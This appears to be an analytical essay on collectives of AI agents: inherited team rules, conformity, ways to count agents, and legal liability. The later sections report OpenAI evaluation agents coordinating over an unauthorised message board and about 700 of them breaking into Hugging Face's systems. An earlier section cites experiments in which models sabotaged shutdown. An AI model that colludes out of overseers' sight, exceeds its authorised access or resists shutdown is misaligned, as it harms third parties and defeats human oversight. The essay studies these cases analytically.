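| Comparison | What it tests | Relic | Conformity study |
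|---|---|---|---|
| New members, same model, nothing inherited | What the model does by itself | Yes | Yes, in populations that start evenly divided |
| New members, same model, old rules or opinions | What the record adds | Yes, with edited rules | No |
| Old members, rules erased | What members' memories and habits carry | No | Does not apply, as members have no memories |
| New members, different model, old rules or opinions | Whether the record works with other weights | No | In effect, by starting different models from the same opinions |

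Relic's transfer experiment supports the view that the files helped the new teams. All the new teams used the same model, so the model cannot explain why those with inherited rules did better, though it does explain part of what every team did. Du and colleagues did not give the six rules to new teams running on another model, so it is unknown how much the files' effect depends on the model. They did give a similar package of protocols to a single agent, which passed 70.9% of tests on 25 tasks with the protocols and 64.2% without them. Part of what the protocols preserve may therefore be careful programming in general, with no special connection to teamwork.

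Nobody has yet tested what Relic's members pass to one another without protocols. Researchers could erase the protocols halfway through a run and then replace the members a few at a time. If newcomers still had their changes reviewed because older members insisted on it, the members would be passing on the rule through interaction, as wood ants do.

In the conformity study, the lasting opinion depends on both the model and the list. The same model can settle on either opinion, depending on the opinions the population starts with, so the weights alone do not determine the outcome. Models also differ in how they respond to a large majority. When De Marzo and colleagues started a population of Llama 3.1 8B agents, a smaller model from Meta, with a large majority for "biological sex classification", the population moved back towards "gender self-identification", whereas Gemma 3 27B usually stayed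 with the majority.

In this study, agents interact only by reading one another's answers. De Marzo and colleagues point out that an invented list of answers could influence an agent in the same way, even if no other agents existed. But a single agent's reply to such a list has no lasting effect, because no other agent reads it. In the population, each reply becomes part of what the next agent reads, and this sustains the majority.

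Other groups combine the carriers differently. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), language-model agents learn from the results they observe and vote on a common norm, which the system announces to all agents before their next decisions. Whether a useful norm emerges depends on the vote, the model's biases, the design of the prompts and how faithfully the group retains the norm.

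*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes populations with real turnover and no common rule book. Each new agent inherits a slightly altered copy of an existing agent's prompt, somewhat as offspring inherit genes. In one condition, populations moved towards shorter but less accurate answers. By the end of 8 of the 10 runs in that condition, every agent descended from a single founder, which happened in none of the 10 runs in a neutral condition. A population like this can change its behaviour as its members are replaced, as the plants did in wet years.

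New members may behave as the old ones did because they are following the team's rule, or because the model behaves that way in any team. We can't tell which from their behavior alone. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) makes a similar point about social norms among AI agents. It recommends measuring what agents expect of one another and isolating the mechanisms that shape those expectations.

### Whether the designers' rules leave the team any autonomy

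One could object that a Relic team has no autonomy because it only does what its designers arranged, and much of the system supports this objection. A formula with fixed weights scores each possible action on 32 features, including the risk of breaking a protocol, and the language model plays no part in the routine choice of what to do next. The designers set the number of approvals a rule needs, and the system can supply missing approvals once a proposal has waited for 24 steps. The system came with two rules, one of which requires review before a merge. Members are also instructed to ask for a standing rule when an avoidable mistake keeps recurring.

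Du and colleagues call the protocols that members proposed "autonomous", to distinguish them from those that came with the system. In 60 runs, members proposed 497 protocols and adopted 405, of which 280 remained in use long enough to count as established. The members' contribution was therefore substantial but limited. Nearly nine in ten of the established protocols concerned reviewing changes, releasing software or checking evidence, and a template named the same two roles as reviewers and approvers of every one.

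The objection does not affect autonomy in Floridi and Sanders's sense. After receiving its task, a Relic team works to the end of its run without further instructions from a person. It is autonomous if its boundary includes the scheduler that gives each member its turn, but if the scheduler is outside, every turn is an external stimulus. The conformity population depends in the same way on the program that questions its agents. Nobody told those agents to follow the majority, but without the program they would never change their opinions.

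If autonomy means governing oneself, the objection is much stronger, though it applies to some teams more than others. The new teams in the transfer experiment worked under six rules they could not change. The original teams could decide which rules to have, but not what counted as a valid vote or how much weight a rule carried in choosing the next action. Companies also work under charters they cannot amend alone, and we do not usually conclude that they govern nothing. A Relic team could govern more of its own work if its members could revise the approval procedure and the weights in the formula, although the researchers would still decide which tests measured its success.

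## Many running copies of one model: one agent or many?

Du and colleagues set the size of each Relic team at eight before starting it, so the number of agents was known. When an agent can start copies of itself during a task, the number isn't known in advance. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with an example set in 2030. Someone with a slow internet connection lets an assistant called Claude 6.1-Agent improve it. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on another company's model, and sends out small, cheap Qwen agents to survey nearby networks. A home device, Alexa, coordinates with them. Three months later, two FBI agents visit because the house has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. By then the Qwen agents no longer exist, the other systems deny doing anything wrong, and nobody will claim another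 Claude that appears in the logs.

Arbel and colleagues, two legal scholars and a philosopher, give two reasons for wanting to know how many agents this story contains. The first is to find the person behind a harmful act. This requires only what they call "thin" identity, which links every act to a person but can leave the number of agents open. The second is to influence the AI agents themselves, for instance by taking away money they need. This requires "thick" identity, which distinguishes one agent from another. They argue that the law needs both, because people who delegate work to agents cannot watch every decision. If the law could punish a supermarket for its employees' violence but never the employees, it would lose its influence over the people best placed to prevent that violence.

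### Four ways to count

If we count models, the first Claude and its seventeen copies are one agent, because they have the same weights. But every other copy of that model in the world is then part of the same agent, whatever its user wants. Arbel and colleagues imagine two copies with different instructions, one to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to book one to Copenhagen. Both copies' goals might be met as long as somebody books a flight, or the copies might work against each other, and we cannot tell which from their identical weights. Counting models also makes the Qwen agents separate from the Claudes, even though they were all working on the same job.

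If we count instances, meaning running copies that each have their own context, there are eighteen Claudes. This fits the way the assistant divided the work, but an instance may last only a few minutes, and the Qwen agents were no longer running by the time anyone thought of questioning them. Copying also makes it hard to say which instance is which. If someone copies the weights, the instructions and the whole conversation so far, both copies have a record of starting the job, and neither has a better claim to be the original.

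Arbel and colleagues prefer to count agents by their goals, and explain why with the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either of them does wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care what happens to Anna, blaming Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But suppose each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will then gladly confess to whatever Betty did, and only punishing both will deter either, so for this purpose the twins are one agent. The eighteen Claudes could likewise be one agent, eighteen or some number in between. The account is functional because it depends only on whether the instances behave as if they were pursuing a coherent set of goals, not on whether any of them is conscious.

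It is hard to tell from their behavior what goals the copies have. Copies with the same goal may behave differently because they have different jobs, and copies with different goals may behave alike for a while. A goal can also refer to whoever has it. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when her friend reaches the top. Similarly, a copy that wants to be the one who helps the user might treat the other copies as rivals.

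Arbel and colleagues suggest that some models extend their concern for themselves to their copies. They cite experiments by Palisade Research in which some models sabotaged attempts to switch them off. These models did so more often when their instructions added that the computer held the only copy of them and that they would never run again. This evidence is weak, because the added words also made the shutdown sound more final, and that alone might have changed the models' behaviour.

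The last option is to count everything that contributed to the result as one agent. In the story this includes Alexa and an outside mapping service whose operators insist that it only passed on data. In one version it also includes an innocent Claude that other agents had lured into a trap. A group this wide may have no common goal, and punishing it would then miss its target, as punishing Anna did.

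### A company run by AI agents

To address these problems, Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of legal person, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which people would own and AI agents would run. They do not expect anyone to solve the problems by inspecting AI agents.

1. A human owner registers the A-corp publicly. It can own property, make contracts and be sued.
2. An AI manager receives a secret digital key. The law recognises an act as the A-corp's only if it carries a certificate that depends on this key.
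3. The manager issues limited permissions to other agents. One copy may look at network settings but not change them, while another may spend up to $100.
4. After an accident, investigators trace the permission back to the A-corp, and from there to its owner.

This would establish thin identity for acts that carry the certificate. For thick identity, the proposal relies on agents needing money and computing power whatever their goals. If a manager shares its key with an agent that has other goals, that agent will soon spend the A-corp's money on them. The manager will have no legal remedy, because the law treats every act under the key as the A-corp's own. Managers will therefore share control mainly with agents that have the same goals, and A-corps whose managers choose badly will go bankrupt. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents, without outsiders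 having to know how many instances they contain.

Ordinary companies also choose their managers carefully and fail when they choose badly, so the mechanism is plausible for agents that have to trade. But bankruptcy removes a badly run A-corp only after it has done some harm. The proposal also assumes that agents cannot get far without resources of their own. Arbel and colleagues say that copied weights with no money to run on are like DNA in a test tube. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, study agents that steal computing power, and agents that could do this would need an A-corp much less.

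### A controller and its subagents

Crawley and Tanaka need a rule for counting because they want to predict whether a population of agents will grow. If *N* units cooperate, their model gives

τ d*N*/d*t* = *N* [κ*p*(*N*) − μ]

Here τ is the time one joint attempt to add units takes, and *p*(*N*) is its chance of success. A successful attempt adds κ units for each existing one, and the population loses a fraction μ of its units during each attempt. With the invented values κ = 0.5 and μ = 0.1, the population grows only if *p*(*N*) is above 0.2. If larger groups succeed more often, a small group may die out while a larger group of the same agents grows.

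Crawley and Tanaka define a unit as an active AI system that can help to add others. They do not count machines, processes or copied weights that nobody is running. A system that is already running adds one unit when it joins the population, even though no new copy has started. They count a controller and its internal subagents as a single unit if they all "act as one system".

Under this rule, the assistant and its seventeen copies are one unit if the copies only carry out its assignments and report back. But deciding whether they "act as one system" takes a good deal of judgement. In the growth model, units are things the population can lose separately, which suggests a more exact test. If stopping the assistant stops all the copies, the population has lost one unit. If the copies carry on and can still recruit others, they should have been counted as separate units from the start.

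### When every part has been replaced

The Ship of Theseus is an old puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every plank, one by one. Arbel and colleagues describe an AI version in which an agent receives new weights, new instructions and a new context. For example, a firm might update the weights of an accountant's AI assistant in March, the accountant might rewrite its instructions in June, and somebody might clear its context in September. Nothing that made up the assistant in January would then still be in use. They point out that appealing to psychological continuity does not settle how much change an agent can survive.

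Thomas Hobbes made the ship of Theseus puzzle harder by imagining that someone keeps the old planks and builds a second ship from them. This is easy to do with software, because anyone who has kept the January files can load them on another computer and run the January assistant alongside the September one.

If the assistant ran an A-corp, a contract the A-corp had signed in January would still bind it, whichever version of the assistant now held the key. The other party to the contract needs to know this. But a client who wants to know whether the September assistant will treat her expenses as the January one did would have to give both versions the same accounts and compare the results, because the transition rule can change while the key stays the same.

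Xie (2026), in *Dalek*, objects that when the same model and prompt run in two places, whoever deployed them decides whether they are one agent or two. Dalek is an experimental system that Xie describes as a "machine plus members". The language model is only one member; the machine can replace it, and two models can work side by side. The machine is a particular individual because of a description of the parts it should have and a record of what has happened to it. A restart clears unfinished work from memory but keeps the description and the record, so the same individual continues. When the machine makes a copy, the copy inherits the description but starts with an empty record, so it is a new individual.

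In one run, Xie removed the part that controls copying. The language model wrote a replacement from Xie's specification. The machine installed it and used it to produce an offspring, which inherited the new part and produced its own offspring. By Xie's standard, the machine remained the same individual throughout. The one part that cannot be replaced during an individual's lifetime is the program that delivers messages and keeps the record, so a new version of it can take effect only in the individual's offspring.

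The rule works less well when somebody else does the copying. An operator who duplicated all the machine's files, including its record, would have two machines with the same description and the same past. Their records would differ from the next entry onwards, but neither machine would be the original by Xie's definition.

Cryptography offers a stricter way to fix an agent's identity. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, calculates the weights of a small neural network from a secret key and publishes a fingerprint of them on a blockchain, a public record that many computers check. The blockchain accepts a change in the agent's state only if the weights still match the fingerprint and the key has signed the change. Suzuki's 416-weight agent ran for 2.36 days, and the blockchain rejected an attempt to substitute another network. Two copies with the same key did not diverge,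 while agents with different keys did.

| Way of counting | Can the agent survive new weights? | Is a copy a new agent? |
|---|---|---|
| A-corp | Yes, if the A-corp continues | No, as long as it acts for the same A-corp |
| Controller and subagents | Left open, since the rule counts units at one time | Only if it does more than act as part of its controller's system |
| Machine plus members | Yes, if the machine installs the new model as a member | Yes, if the machine made it |
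| Weights derived from a key | No | No, if it has the same key |

Suzuki's method could not be applied directly to a language model, because it uses a secret key to determine the weights, whereas a language model's weights are determined by training. The method also cannot protect the identity from someone who steals the key, and Suzuki lists the key's safekeeping as an assumption. Even with perfect security, we could use separate keys to identify which of a thousand agents sent a message, but not to determine whether the thousand were working together.

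### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing cybersecurity evaluations broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they had been communicating through an unauthorised message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did, and report on this in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, each from its own sandbox, a closed test environment. Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, draws on the full report and adds that the agents exchanged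 more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

The investigation covers little of how the group began. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at the week from 7 to 13 July. The web version of the report by Wijk and colleagues lists a longer period, starting on 26 June. OpenAI staff traced the origins of the breach to 7 May, seven weeks before that period starts, according to Forlini's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026).

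The number of agents in the incident is small if we count models and about 1,200 if we count instances. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to one internal research model, though the company was evaluating several. Crawley and Tanaka's rule also gives roughly 1,200, counting any agent with subagents once. They cite the incident as a case of recruiting systems that were already running, so in their terms the population grew whenever another agent joined, even if OpenAI had started that agent days before.

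Counting by goals gives no clear number. Some agents risked ending their own runs to produce information useful to others, which agents interested only in their own success would have no reason to do. But other agents had to recruit them, and looked for those with little budget left. One agent promised to take part, then tried to delay, and agreed again when another reminded it of its commitment. If all the agents had shared a single goal, none would have needed to be recruited or reminded. A LessWrong page on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* also mentions an agent that refused to take part because it judged another agent's conduct malicious. The agents were therefore somewhere between the twins who care only about themselves and the twins who do not mind which of them succeeds. Even this is uncertain, because it relies partly on the agents' written reasoning, which,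 as Grinbaum warns, may not faithfully report what caused their behaviour.

### What later agents took over

Grinbaum's account suggests that tasks and conventions passed to agents that joined later. Agents marked their messages with words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP, and named an "owner" for shared resources. The agent that helped set up the main board later handed a dossier of its accumulated work to another agent. That agent became an important coordinator and gave out many assignments, which the recipients often delegated further. Coordinators disappeared, but other agents took over their projects, and newcomers found the conventions already in use.

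The dossier is better evidence of inheritance than the conventions are. Grinbaum points out that words like "veto" and "owner" were in all the agents' training data. Many of the agents probably also ran on the same model, so a newcomer might have come up with similar labels without reading the board. But the second coordinator's weights could not have contained what the first agent found out that week. To learn how much the board contributed to the conventions, researchers could compare newcomers that read the old messages with newcomers that find the board empty, in a properly closed test environment.

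The group as a whole plausibly meets Floridi and Sanders's criteria at a level of abstraction that records messages and actions. It acted on its surroundings and responded to them, it went on for days without anyone telling it what to do next, and its conventions changed how it handled the same request. Unlike a single agent's habits, the conventions belonged to the group, since they remained when that agent's run ended.

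### Less than a company

Grinbaum calls this group "the Board", to distinguish it from the software that stored the messages. Nobody designed the Board, it persists as agents come and go, and its members have different roles. It also influences its members, because they treat its requests as reasons to act. Grinbaum describes it as "self-transcendent", meaning that the agents together produce an order that each of them then meets as an outside constraint. A queue, for example, consists only of the people standing in it, but the next person to arrive finds it already there and goes to the back.

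Self-transcendence does not make the Board an agent, since a queue has it too and is not an agent. Grinbaum credits the Board with "less than corporate agency". It has no fixed membership, no single procedure for reaching decisions, and no way for others to hold it responsible. List and Pettit's conditions for group agency require more unity than this. The shop company's three directors could reverse a decision by voting again, but no vote on the board would have bound all 1,200 agents.

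Journalists soon described the agents as a "swarm" and a "hive mind". Grinbaum compares this with the Book of the Watchers, an ancient Jewish text in which two hundred angels swear an oath on Mount Hermon before committing a great sin together, because their leader fears that the others will back out and leave him to be punished alone. Grinbaum calls it a "Hermon moment" when people retell a gradual process as if it had begun with such an act. The July records contain no oath, and the first message on the main board was a request for help. The group also had no single leader. The coordinator that received the dossier looks like one, but it was not the main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face.

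Grinbaum warns that once the Board becomes the villain in the retelling, the people who designed, deployed and supervised the agents may receive less scrutiny.

### What the unit changes for liability

The case against OpenAI, if there is one, depends on what the company's staff knew and could have prevented, and hardly at all on how many agents there were. The agents were all running in OpenAI's evaluations, so thin identity is easy to establish. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, that responders traced the activity to agents using a message board, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The models were also running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* maintains that the guardrails it uses in production would have detected the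 incident as unsafe. If so, the company had a suitable precaution available.

The choice of unit affects what a careful developer should test. Crawley and Tanaka argue that even tests of small groups cannot guarantee that a larger population of the same agents is safe, and they recommend increasing the number gradually under controlled conditions. A developer who treats each instance as a separate agent may see no need for this and test instances one at a time. After July 2026, a developer could hardly claim that coordination among agents meant to work alone was unforeseeable.

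How we count the agents matters more when the law tries to act on the agents themselves. Penalizing an instance achieves nothing once its run has ended. Withdrawing or retraining a model affects all its copies, including the one that refused to take part and any that were doing harmless work elsewhere. Deleting the board would remove the conventions, but the Board has no assets to compensate Hugging Face and could not answer a charge.

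An A-corp could pay a victim, but the amount would depend on how the owner grouped the agents. Suppose 1,200 agents work for a single A-corp with $12 million, and 700 of them cause $3 million of damage. The victim can recover all of it without identifying the agents involved. If the owner had instead given each agent its own A-corp with $10,000, a victim who could identify only one of the agents involved would recover $10,000. To recover everything, she would have to prove that at least 300 were involved. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose no more than they have invested, so an owner has some reason to divide the agents up. They expect the cost of registering and funding each A-corp to discourage this, and courts can already make owners pay personally when a company has too little capital.

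Arbel and colleagues mention a paternity case in Brazil in which a DNA test could not show which of two identical twins was the father, and neither would admit it. The court ordered both to pay child support. If courts treated copies of a model the same way, the copies' owners would have a good reason to keep records of which copy did what. The approach would also need a limit, because a rule that made every user of the model liable would include people whose copies had no part in the harm.
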